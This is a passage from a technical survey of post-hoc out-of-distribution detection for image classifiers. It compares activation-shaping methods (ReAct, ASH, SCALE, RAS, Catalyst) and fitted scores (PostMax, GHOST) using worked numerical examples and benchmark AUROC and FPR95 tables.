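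The choice of percentile matters a great deal. These are averages over four collections of unknown images:

| Percentile | Cut-off | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
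| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 1.2% |

Clipping activations at the 90th percentile gives an FPR95 27 points lower than the plain energy score and 25 points lower than the best earlier method compared. Clipping at the 65th percentile is worse than not clipping. The system can avoid losing classification accuracy by taking the label from the original features and using the clipped ones only to decide whether to reject.

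The gain also depends on the data. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4%, but on textures it fell only from 53.7% to 47.3%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 32.9%.

### ASH and SCALE: edits relative to the image itself

ASH, introduced in 2022, removes small features instead of limiting large ones. For each image, it zeroes every feature below a chosen percentile of that image's features. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic note, citing their group's work on ASH, that a network still performs well after losing up to 90% of its activations this way.

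ASH comes in three versions, which Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out side by side. ASH-P leaves the surviving features unchanged. ASH-B replaces them all with their mean. ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

$Q$ is the sum of all the features and $Q_p$ is the sum of those above the percentile. SCALE (2024) multiplies every feature by the same $e^r$ and prunes none.

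In the example, suppose the percentile keeps the two largest features. Then $Q$ is 10, $Q_p$ is 8, $r$ is 1.25 and $e^r$ is 3.49.

| Method | Edited features | Logits | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 2, 1, 1, 0) | 5, 4 | 5.31 |
| ReAct, $c = 3$ | (3, 2, 1, 1, 0) | 2, 4 | 4.13 |
| ASH-P | (6, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 2 | 5.05 |
| ASH-B | (4, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 4 | 4.13 |
| ASH-S | (20.94, 6.98, 0, 0, 0) | 17.45, 6.98 | 17.45 |
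| SCALE | (20.94, 6.98, 3.49, 3.49, 0) | 17.45, 13.96 | 17.48 |

A score means little without another image's score to compare it with. The flatter vector (2.4, 2.2, 2, 1.8, 1.6) also sums to 10, but its two largest features sum to only 4.6, so $r$ is 2.17 and SCALE multiplies the features by 8.79. SCALE therefore favours images whose activation is spread over many features, while a sum of cubes favours images whose activation is concentrated in a few.

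Like a low temperature, the large multiplier brings the energy score close to the largest logit, so in practice SCALE's score is $e^r$ times MaxLogit. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the largest logit's share of the energy score on ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network. The share averaged 0.94 for known images and 0.88 for unknown ones before scaling, and 1.00 for both after scaling with a corrected ratio.

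In the theoretical argument for SCALE, features are assumed to follow the same kind of cut-off normal distributions as in ReAct's, with a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation for known images than for unknown ones. For some percentile, the largest features then make up a smaller share of the total in known images, so scaling helps and pruning hurts. Guglielmo and Masana found that the assumption failed in three of the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark. In those three, pruning separated known from unknown images better than scaling did over a wide range of percentiles.

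For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting unseen classes rose from 84.0% with the plain energy score to 87.2% with ReAct, 89.7% with ASH-S and 90.4% with SCALE. But for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE lowered it from 90.0% with the plain energy score to 85.2%.

### Training statistics and labels

ReAct needs images from the known classes to set its cut-off, while ASH and SCALE use the image being scored. All three methods require the user to choose a percentile.

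ReAct and ASH can both change the predicted class because they alter some features and leave others alone. SCALE multiplies every feature by the same factor but leaves the biases unchanged, so it can change the predicted class only when the classes have different biases. Suppose the features contribute 1.0 to one class's logit and 0.9 to another's, and the biases are 0 and 0.2. The logits are then 1.0 and 1.1, so the classifier predicts the second class. Multiplying the features by 3.49 changes the logits to 3.49 and 3.34, so the classifier predicts the first class instead.

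Djurisic and colleagues avoid this with LTS, which instead multiplies the logits, biases included, by the square of the ratio. In the five-feature example the square is 1.56, so the logits become 7.81 and 6.25. The label cannot change because the logits stay in the same order. In Kim and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, LTS and SCALE perform almost identically, with AUROCs of 90.1% and 90.2%.

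### Deriving the best curve

Researchers chose all these edits by hand. In *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead ask which edit would be best. They consider edits that treat each feature separately, multiplying a feature of value $z$ by a factor $\theta(z)$. ReAct, for example, has $\theta(z) = 1$ up to the cut-off $c$ and $\theta(z) = c/z$ above it.

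They divide the range of feature values into $K = 100$ equal intervals and look for one factor $\theta_k$ per interval. For a given image, let $I_k$ be the contribution to the largest logit from all features whose values fall in interval $k$, where each contribution is the feature times its weight. If the edit doesn't change the predicted class, the new largest logit, ignoring the bias, is $\sum_k \theta_k I_k$. The objective is the difference between its averages for known and unknown images:

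$$\max_\theta \; \sum_k \theta_k \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[I_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}[I_k]\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \theta_k^2 = K$$

The constraint is needed because multiplying every feature by a huge number would otherwise count as a large improvement. Under this constraint, the best factors are proportional to the differences in brackets.

Suppose there are only three intervals, and the average contributions are 1, 4 and 2 for known images and 1.2, 2 and 1.8 for unknown ones. The differences are −0.2, 2 and 0.2, and the factors are −0.17, 1.71 and 0.17. The edit keeps the middle values, shrinks the large ones, and shrinks the small ones while flipping their sign.

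Zhao and colleagues found a similar shape for a ResNet-50, using ImageNet as the known data and iNaturalist as the unknown. The hand-made functions approximate this shape. ReAct and a smoother variant, BFAct, reproduce the decline at high values. Another variant, VRA-P, also sets the smallest features to zero, but the derived curve multiplies them by a negative factor, so they count against a known class.

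This derivation needs unknown images, so Zhao and colleagues also propose a version that drops the unknown term, leaving factors proportional to $\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[I_k]$. They argue that subtracting the unknown term changes the direction of the result very little, because unknown images that resemble known ones have contributions in nearly the same proportions, and very different ones have smaller contributions overall. For seven of eight unknown collections, they measured a cosine of at least 0.96 between the average contributions of known and unknown images.

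The simplified formula still reduces very large features without using any information about unknown images. Few features of known images reach the highest intervals, so the total contribution there is small, which makes the factor small. On seven of the eight collections, the simplified formula's AUROC was within half a point of the version fitted to that collection's own unknown images. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, where the simplified formula reached 59.3% and the fitted version reached 70.2%.

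"Optimal" has a narrow meaning here. The objective compares averages and takes no account of how widely the scores vary around them, although AUROC depends on both. The framework also excludes ASH and SCALE, which edit each feature according to the rest of the vector. What the method mainly offers is consistency across networks, as these AUROCs show:

| Network trained on ImageNet | MSP | Energy score | ReAct | ASH-S | Derived curve |
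|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 81.0% | 86.5% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.4% | 67.7% | 76.9% | 18.5% | 82.6% |
| Swin-B | 77.3% | 60.1% | 80.1% | 19.3% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 80.3% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 33.9% | 78.5% |
| Average of eight networks | 78.5% | 74.4% | 81.3% | 38.3% | 83.2% |

Shaping was less useful on small images. Over three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the plain energy score averaged an AUROC of 91.2%, the derived curve 88.3% and ReAct 85.2%. ReAct's average was lower mostly because clipping reduced AUROC from 93.5% to 76.5% on one DenseNet.

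### When features can be negative

ASH-S did much worse than random guessing on the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) found in *CORE* that activation-shaping methods performed very poorly on the same two designs.

The cause lies in the features. ResNet-50 applies ReLU before the last layer, so its features are never negative, but many newer networks omit this step. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, eight of which can produce negative features. Many transformers end with LayerNorm, which centres the features around zero.

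The SCALE ratio $r$ then loses its meaning because positive and negative features cancel in $Q$. For the features (4, 2.5, −1, −2, −3) with the two largest kept, $Q$ is 0.5, $Q_p$ is 6.5 and the multiplier is 1.08. If the last feature changes from −3 to −4, $Q$ becomes −0.5 and the multiplier drops to 0.93. The total absolute activation has increased, but SCALE now shrinks the features. With non-negative features, $r$ is at least 1, so the multiplier is never below 2.72.

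ASH-P doesn't use the ratio and still had an AUROC of only 22.3% on ViT-B/16, so the ratio isn't the only problem. Pruning by value removes negative features first, even those with large magnitudes. ReAct caps only the highest activations and leaves negative features unchanged, which probably explains why it still works on the same network, where it raised AUROC from 72.4% to 79.1%.

Djurisic and colleagues had already handled negative features in LTS by setting them to zero before computing the ratio. In the example, the ratio is then 6.5/6.5 = 1, whatever the negative features are. Kim and colleagues use absolute values instead. These sum to 12.5 and the two largest sum to 7, so the multiplier is 5.96. For non-negative features, the corrected ratio equals the original.

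They also add a penalty based on the predicted class. Each feature either raises or lowers the largest logit, depending on whether its sign matches the sign of its weight. Let $C_p$ be the total of the contributions that raise the logit and $C_n$ the total size of those that lower it. The share

$$A = \frac{C_n}{C_p + C_n}$$

is the anti-coherence. It tends to be higher for unknown images. The new exponent is the corrected ratio minus $\lambda A$, where $\lambda$ is a constant to tune. In the first example, the features contribute +6 and −1 to the logit of 5, so $A$ is 1/7. With $\lambda = 2$, the exponent falls from 1.25 to 0.96 and the multiplier from 3.49 to 2.62.

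Tests on ten ImageNet networks, with five collections of unknown images, separate the effect of each step. These are the average AUROCs for six of the networks:

| Network | MSP | Energy score | SCALE | SCALE, negatives set to zero | SCALE, absolute values | With anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
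| Swin-B | 79.3% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 76.1% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8% | 72.8% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5% | 66.6% | 50.8% | 67.3% | 80.9% | 82.5% |

Taking absolute values repairs the ratio, but on the five networks with negative features it only brings SCALE back to about the level of MSP. Most of the further improvement comes from the anti-coherence penalty. The full method averaged 85.8% across all ten networks, compared with 84.7% for Zhao and colleagues' curve and 81.0% for MSP. It did worse than several simpler scores on CIFAR-100, which Kim and colleagues tentatively attribute to the small number of images per class.

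### One profile for every image

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), uses no percentiles. During setup, it sorts each known image's features by size and averages across images at each rank. This gives a profile of the average largest feature, the average second-largest, and so on. At test time, it replaces the new image's largest feature with the first number in the profile, the second-largest with the second, and so on for every feature.

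If the profile is (4, 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5), the image with features (6, 2, 1, 1, 0) becomes (4, 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5), and an image with features (0, 1, 3, 9, 2) becomes (0.5, 1, 2.5, 4, 1.5). Every image ends up with the same numbers, though the order can differ, so every power sum over the features, including the feature magnitude, is constant. Images then differ only in which features are large and whether those features match the weights of some class.

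Discarding so much information costs surprisingly little. Accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50 went from 76.2% to 76.0%. The AUROCs for detection were:

| Known data and network | Energy score | ReAct | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5% | 88.1% | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
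| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4% | 80.9% | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 79.1% | 68.6% | 81.5% |

RAS ranked first in seven of eight settings by FPR95 but in only five by AUROC, although Guglielmo and Masana state that it beats every competing method in all but one. The competing methods had the advantage of hyperparameters tuned on examples of unknown classes, whereas RAS has nothing to tune and needs only a few unlabelled images from known classes.

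SCALE's lead on ResNet-50 suggests that, on some networks, the distribution of activation within the vector carries useful information, which SCALE uses and RAS discards. On the networks with negative features, SCALE measures this distribution incorrectly, and discarding it works better.

Guglielmo and Masana also tested lowering and raising features separately. One version only lowers features above the profile, much as ReAct does, and the other only raises features below it. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, lowering added 2.0 points to the energy score's AUROC, raising added 2.2, and doing both added 2.9. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone added 1.5 points, but doing both added only 0.2.

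The improvement came mainly from the scores becoming less variable. With ImageNet as the known data, the standard deviation of the energy score fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for known images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for unknown ones. The averages moved slightly closer together, so this edit would have been ruled out if the only goal had been to maximise the difference between them.

The sorted features also help explain why clipping works better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The strongest features of unknown images were above the profile on ImageNet but below it on CIFAR-10, so a ceiling on CIFAR-10 mostly lowers the features of known images.

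### Catalyst: multiplying the score

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, leave the features alone and multiply the finished score by

$$\gamma = \sum_i \min(f_i,\, c)$$

where $f_i$ summarises channel $i$ before pooling by its mean, standard deviation or maximum. When $f_i$ is the mean, $\gamma$ is simply the sum of ReAct's clipped features. With $c = 3$, the features (6, 2, 1, 1, 0) give $\gamma = 7$, which raises the energy score from 5.31 to 37.2. Since the multiplication happens after classification, it can't change the label.

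Like GradNorm, this product combines a sum over the features with a function of the logits. With the mean, it cut the energy score's FPR95 on ImageNet from 57.5% to 28.4% for a ResNet-50. The maximum was slightly worse on ImageNet but much better on CIFAR-10, where its FPR95 was 16.6%, compared with 24.9% for the mean and 35.5% for the energy score alone.

Catalyst worked best when ReAct was applied first. Compared with the best earlier method, this combination lowered FPR95 from 19.7% to 13.2% on CIFAR-10 (a relative reduction of 32.87%) and from 21.9% to 17.0% on ImageNet (22.25%). When CIFAR-100 supplied the unknown images for a CIFAR-10 network, the gain over SCALE was marginal, so Catalyst helps mostly with images that look quite different from the known ones. Hassan and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and adapting Catalyst to transformers remains an open problem.

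### When an edit improves the ranking

An edit can raise the scores of known inputs more, on average, than those of unknown inputs and still make detection worse. In the example from the introduction to AUROC, the known inputs score 9, 7, 6 and 4, and the unknown ones score 5, 3, 2 and 1. If an edit changes the known scores to 13, 8, 6 and 4 and raises the highest unknown score from 5 to 6.5, known scores rise by 1.25 on average and unknown scores by 0.38. But the known input with score 6 now ranks below an unknown one, so AUROC falls from 15/16 to 14/16.

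Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this precise. Call a pair corrected if the edit puts the known input on top where it was not before, and spoiled if the reverse happens. Leaving ties aside,

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\text{corrected}) - \Pr(\text{spoiled})$$

A very small edit to the activations can change the order of a known and an unknown input only if their scores are nearly equal. Under some smoothness conditions, AUROC rises if the edit raises the known input's score more than the unknown input's, on average across these pairs.

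They also prove that any edit that reverses the order of even one pair of inputs lowers AUROC for some choice of known and unknown distributions. The proof takes the input that scored higher before the edit as the only known one and the other as the only unknown one. An edit that preserves every order never lowers AUROC and can raise it only by breaking ties. The theorem shows that the success of ReAct and SCALE depends on which unknown inputs appear, but not that either will fail on realistic data.

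Their experiments illustrate the risk with a different edit, which moves each feature vector towards the training examples of its most similar class. They chose the number of steps on ImageNet, where AUROC on held-out validation images rose from 71.8% to 72.9%. With the same settings, AUROC fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on ImageNet-200. It fell in all nine runs on those datasets, even though the most similar class never changed.

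In a separate test with much smaller edits, the average change in the 5% of pairs with the closest scores correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs predicted the wrong direction on all three of the smaller datasets. Developers can therefore check a new edit with little compute, but they need sample unknowns that resemble the real ones.

### Choosing the settings without sample unknowns

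Most of these methods have at least one percentile or constant to set, usually by trying several values on known unknowns. Sun and colleagues used images of pure random noise to pick ReAct's 90th percentile, and Hassan and colleagues added noise to known images. OpenOOD supplies real photographs for tuning. For ImageNet, these come from OpenImage-O, which also provides one of the benchmark's test sets, so the tuning data match the test data unusually well.

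Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that the choice of tuning images can change which detector comes out best. Their alternative makes unknown classes out of known ones:

1. Pick some of the known classes at random and train a new copy of the network without them.
2. Treat images of the omitted classes as unknown, and repeat with other random choices.
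3. Find the settings that give the highest average AUROC over all the copies.
4. Apply those settings to the original network, which was trained on every class.

Omitting too few classes gives a poor sample of what unknown images look like, and omitting too many makes the copies unlike the original network. Mondal and colleagues therefore tried omitting different numbers of classes and kept the number that did best on freshly drawn samples. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 networks, omitting between one and five classes with ten random choices for each number.

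They compared this procedure with two others that need no real unknown images. One tunes on random noise, and the other on known images with small pixel changes designed to increase the network's loss. The new procedure helped most with detectors that have many settings. VRA, a clipping method with three settings, had the highest AUROC on 10 of 12 combinations of known and unknown data when CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 was the known data. Tuning on noise worked particularly badly in these combinations. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, VRA's AUROC was 71.8% after tuning on noise and 86.2% after tuning on omitted classes.

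For ASH, which has a single setting, the procedure often did worse than using the altered images. Even for PLF, a curve with seven settings, the evidence is weaker than Mondal and colleagues suggest. They write that their procedure won on all five unknown collections for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but their results table shows that it won on three.

Compared with tuning on OpenOOD's real photographs, the procedure sometimes improved detection of unknown images that resemble known ones but worsened detection of dissimilar ones. For PLF on ImageNet, AUROC rose from 76.8% to 78.1% on the similar images and fell from 95.3% to 91.9% on the dissimilar ones. ReAct showed the same pattern on ImageNet-200. This is expected when tuning on omitted classes, because they come from the same dataset as the known ones. However, VRA on ImageNet got worse on both kinds of image.

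The procedure also loses much of the convenience of a post-hoc score, because it requires the full labelled training set and dozens of training runs. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that this could require too much computation for large language models. Someone who has only a downloaded network can't use the procedure and has to rely on a default percentile or a method with nothing to tune.

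## PostMax and GHOST: fitted models that use feature magnitude

PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR have no percentile or constant to tune. Each computes a simple score from an image's features and logits and adjusts the score using statistics from the training images. Terrance Boult, who co-wrote the OpenMax paper, also co-wrote all three of these papers.

### Dividing the largest logit by the feature magnitude

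PostMax has two steps. In the first, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), divide the largest logit by the feature magnitude:

$$\ell = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert \varphi \rVert}$$

The toy image has features (2, 1) and a largest logit of 3, so its ratio is 3/2.24, or 1.34. Without biases, each logit is proportional to the feature magnitude, so the ratio depends only on the direction of the features and the lengths of the weight rows. The vectors (20, 10) and (0.2, 0.1) also have a ratio of 1.34, although their energy scores are 30.00 and 1.41.

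Dividing the logit by the feature magnitude helps when unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones. Cruz and colleagues found this pattern in large ImageNet networks, although Vaze and colleagues had found the opposite in a small one. In one example, Cruz and colleagues compared 20 known images of one class with images from five unknown collections that the network assigned to the same class. The average magnitude was 3.48 for the known images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the unknown collections. The average ratio of logit to magnitude was 2.64 for the known images and at most 1.84 for the unknown collections. These averages imply raw logits of about 9 in both groups, so the raw logit alone would barely separate them.

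If a network gives unknown images shorter vectors, dividing by the magnitude discards useful evidence, so Cruz and colleagues suggest multiplying by it instead. Finding out whether unknown images have shorter vectors requires samples of them, which PostMax doesn't otherwise need to compute its score.

The choice of norm seems to matter little. On one network, with textures as the unknown images, PostMax performed about the same whether it divided by the sum of the absolute features, the Euclidean length or the largest absolute feature.

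Van den Bergh and colleagues add 1 to the magnitude before dividing, because some training methods produce vectors shorter than 1. The toy image then scores 0.93, (20, 10) scores 1.28 and (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.25. This version gives long vectors higher scores than short ones that point in the same direction.

### The generalised Pareto fit

The second step converts the ratio to a number between 0 and 1. PostMax collects the ratios of all correctly labelled training images, pools them across classes and fits a generalised Pareto distribution. Its cumulative distribution function is

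$$\Psi(\ell) = 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

for $\ell$ above $\mu$, and 0 below it. The location $\mu$ sets where the distribution starts, the scale $\sigma$ sets how far it spreads, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly its tail thins out. If $\xi$ is negative, the distribution ends at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, and $\Psi$ is 1 beyond that point. As $\xi$ approaches 0, the distribution becomes exponential, and a positive $\xi$ gives a heavier tail.

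With invented values of $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\xi = -0.5$, the formula becomes $1 - (1.5 - \ell)^2$ for ratios between 0.5 and 1.5. The toy image's ratio of 1.34 gives 0.975, so about 97.5% of the training images in the fit have a lower ratio.

The choice of distribution comes from the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the companion to the theorem behind OpenMax's Weibull fit. If the maximum of many draws has a limiting distribution, then as a cut-off $u$ approaches the upper end of the range, the distribution of the amounts by which values above $u$ exceed it approaches a generalised Pareto distribution with the same $\xi$. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 0.9 exceed it by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, which is a generalised Pareto distribution with $\xi = -1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$.

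PostMax applies the generalised Pareto distribution well outside the range that the theorem covers. The theorem requires a high cut-off, but Cruz and colleagues suggest using the smallest value among correctly classified training images, so the fit includes every such image and not just those with the highest ratios. They present this as an advantage over OpenMax, which requires choosing a tail size. The density of a generalised Pareto distribution rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat, so it cannot match ratios that cluster around a typical value.

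The theorem also describes the high end of the distribution, whereas PostMax rejects images with low ratios. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images lies near the 5th percentile of their ratios. OpenMax, by contrast, fits its curve to the large distances that lead it to reject an image.

### Why the curve cannot change the ranking

PostMax uses the same $\Psi$ for every class, and $\Psi$ never decreases, so it never reverses the order of two ratios. With the invented parameters, ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.34 become 0.51, 0.75 and 0.975, and a threshold of 1.0 on the ratio accepts the same images as a threshold of 0.75 on the transformed score. AUROC, FPR95 and AUOSCR therefore don't change, except where $\Psi$ is flat. For example, all ratios below $\mu$ become 0, which creates ties but cannot correct a wrong ordering.

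Any improvement in ranking over MaxLogit must therefore come from the division. OpenMax, by contrast, fits a separate curve for each class, which can reverse the order of two inputs. For example, a ratio of 1.0 could become 0.9 under one class's curve while a ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.7 under another's.

The fitted curve might still help an operator choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 should reject about 5% of known images if the curve fits well and new images resemble the training images. But sorting the training ratios and taking the 5th percentile would do the same without assuming a distribution.

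### Tests of PostMax

Cruz and colleagues ran their main tests on two ImageNet networks, the transformer Hiera-H and the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-H. They compared PostMax with MSP, MaxLogit, SCALE and NNGuide, which adjusts the network's confidence according to how similar an image's features are to those of stored training images. The AUROCs for Hiera-H were:

| Unknown images | PostMax | MSP | MaxLogit | NNGuide | SCALE |
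|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 96% | 92% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| NINCO | 87% | 83% | 79% | 69% | 73% |
| OpenImage-O | 95% | 88% | 80% | 88% | 72% |
| Places | 89% | 83% | 75% | 85% | 67% |
| SUN | 90% | 84% | 78% | 85% | 71% |
| Textures | 93% | 88% | 86% | 74% | 83% |
| 21K-P Easy | 86% | 79% | 72% | 80% | 65% |

NINCO's makers checked each of its images for objects from the known classes. 21K-P Easy contains ImageNet-21K classes that differ greatly in meaning from the known ones, while 21K-P Hard contains classes closely related to them. PostMax also had the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR95 on all seven collections with ConvNeXtV2-H.

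Cruz and colleagues also propose operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), which takes the choice of a threshold into account. For a threshold θ, open-set accuracy is

$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha\,\text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\bigl(1-\text{FPR}(\theta)\bigr)$$

where CCR is the correct classification rate, FPR is the false positive rate and $\alpha$ is usually the share of known images. The threshold that maximises this accuracy on a validation set, with sample unknowns, is then applied to new images of both kinds. OOSA is the accuracy on those new images.

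PostMax's advantage was less consistent on OOSA. When the sample unknowns came from 21K-P Hard, PostMax scored 81.8% on 21K-P Easy with Hiera-H, compared with 74.0% for MSP. On NINCO, PostMax scored 74.0% and MSP 73.9%, even though PostMax's AUROC was four points higher. With a third network, ConvNeXt-L, PostMax scored 69.8% on NINCO and MSP scored 70.1%.

In a separate test, Cruz and colleagues set the threshold with 21K-P Easy and tested on 21K-P Hard. On Hiera-H, PostMax ranked the images better than MSP (AUROC of 77% against 73%) but had a lower OOSA (63.4% against 67.3%), because the threshold chosen on unknowns dissimilar to the known classes did not suit similar ones. The fitted curve cannot prevent this, because it contains no information about unknown images.

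The benefit also depends on the known data. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025), PostMax had the highest AUROC of nine methods for a classifier of African animals but the third-lowest for one of Swedish animals.

### GHOST: a mean and a spread for every feature

PostMax divides by the same kind of norm whatever class the network predicts. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, instead compare the features with what is normal for the predicted class. For each class $k$ and feature $d$, they compute the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ over the training images of that class that the network labels correctly. At test time, GHOST takes the predicted class $\hat k$, adds up the absolute standardised deviations and divides the largest logit by the total:

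$$s = \sum_d \frac{|\varphi_d - \mu_{\hat k,d}|}{\sigma_{\hat k,d}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{z_{\hat k}}{s}$$

For example, suppose a class has mean features (4, 1, 0.5), standard deviations (1, 0.5, 0.25) and weight row (2, 1, 0), and the network assigns three images to it. The first image has features (4.5, 1.25, 0.25), so its logit is 10.25. Its standardised deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2. Dividing the logit by this sum gives a GHOST score of 5.13.

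| Image | Features | Logit | PostMax ratio | Sum of deviations | GHOST score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (4.5, 1.25, 0.25) | 10.25 | 2.19 | 2 | 5.13 |
| Unexpected third feature | (4.5, 1.25, 3) | 10.25 | 1.85 | 11 | 0.93 |
| Weak | (2, 0.5, 0.25) | 4.50 | 2.17 | 4 | 1.13 |

MaxLogit cannot separate the first two images, because the weight for the third feature is 0. PostMax ranks the second image lower, but gives the weak image almost the same ratio as the typical one. GHOST gives both unusual images low scores. Its score can therefore drop when a vector is either too long or too short for its class, so the method doesn't require unknown images to have longer or shorter vectors in general.

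Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that the score falls as the features move away from the class mean, which would satisfy Bendale and Boult's formal condition for open-set recognition. The score does fall if the logit stays fixed and positive, but moving away from the mean can also raise the logit. Multiplying the typical image's features by ten gives a logit of 102.5 and a sum of deviations of 72, so the GHOST score is 1.42. As the multiplier grows, the score approaches 1.28 rather than 0. A threshold of 1 would accept such an image however far it was from the class mean.

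GHOST, short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, assumes that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran 1.28 million tests of this assumption, one for each combination of 1,000 classes and 1,280 features of MAE-H, a large vision transformer. They rejected normality in 2.79% of cases and describe this as the expected rate at 95% confidence. But their correction for multiple testing limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%, so almost all of the roughly 36,000 rejections must be real departures from normality.

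These departures may not matter much, because the score uses only means and standard deviations, and it uses absolute deviations where a Gaussian density would use squared ones. Treating the features separately may matter more, since two features that always rise together count twice. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave to future work a version that accounts for such correlations.

### GHOST's results

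The main tests used MAE-H and ConvNeXtV2-H, both trained on ImageNet, with MSP, MaxLogit and NNGuide as the baselines. The supplement adds other methods, including KNN, which scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in feature space. PostMax is missing from these comparisons, although Rabinowitz and colleagues cite it. The AUROCs for MAE-H were:

| Unknown images | GHOST | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score | ReAct | KNN |
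|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21K-P Easy | 84% | 79% | 75% | 70% | 84% | 86% |
| 21K-P Hard | 81% | 75% | 71% | 68% | 75% | 70% |
| NINCO | 91% | 83% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84% |
| OpenImage-O | 95% | 87% | 82% | 77% | 93% | 94% |

GHOST led clearly on 21K-P Hard and NINCO, but ReAct and KNN matched or nearly matched it on the other two collections. KNN had a slightly better FPR95 overall. With ConvNeXtV2-H, GHOST did no better than MSP on two more collections, Places and SUN, which contain scenes.

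GHOST's results were weaker on DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network in which 8.27% of the feature distributions failed the normality test. On 21K-P Easy, GHOST's AUROC was 77%, compared with 79% for both MaxLogit and the energy score. The decline could be due to the lower accuracy or the less normal features, and one network isn't enough to tell which. Rabinowitz and colleagues recommend testing a network's features for normality before using GHOST on it.

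### Easy and hard classes

A single threshold can reject far more known images in some classes than in others, so Guarrera and colleagues set one per class. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured these differences by ranking the known classes by accuracy without rejection and comparing the top and bottom tenths. As they tightened the threshold to admit fewer unknown images, MSP kept many images from the easiest classes but lost those from the hardest much faster. With GHOST, both groups lost images at similar rates. When fewer than 10% of unknown images got through, GHOST did better on the hardest classes than most other methods did on the easiest.

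They summarised the inequality with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the correct classification rate across classes, divided by its mean. For MAE-H, with thresholds that accepted 10% of the unknown images, it was:

| Unknown images | GHOST | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21K-P Easy | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 21K-P Hard | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
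| NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

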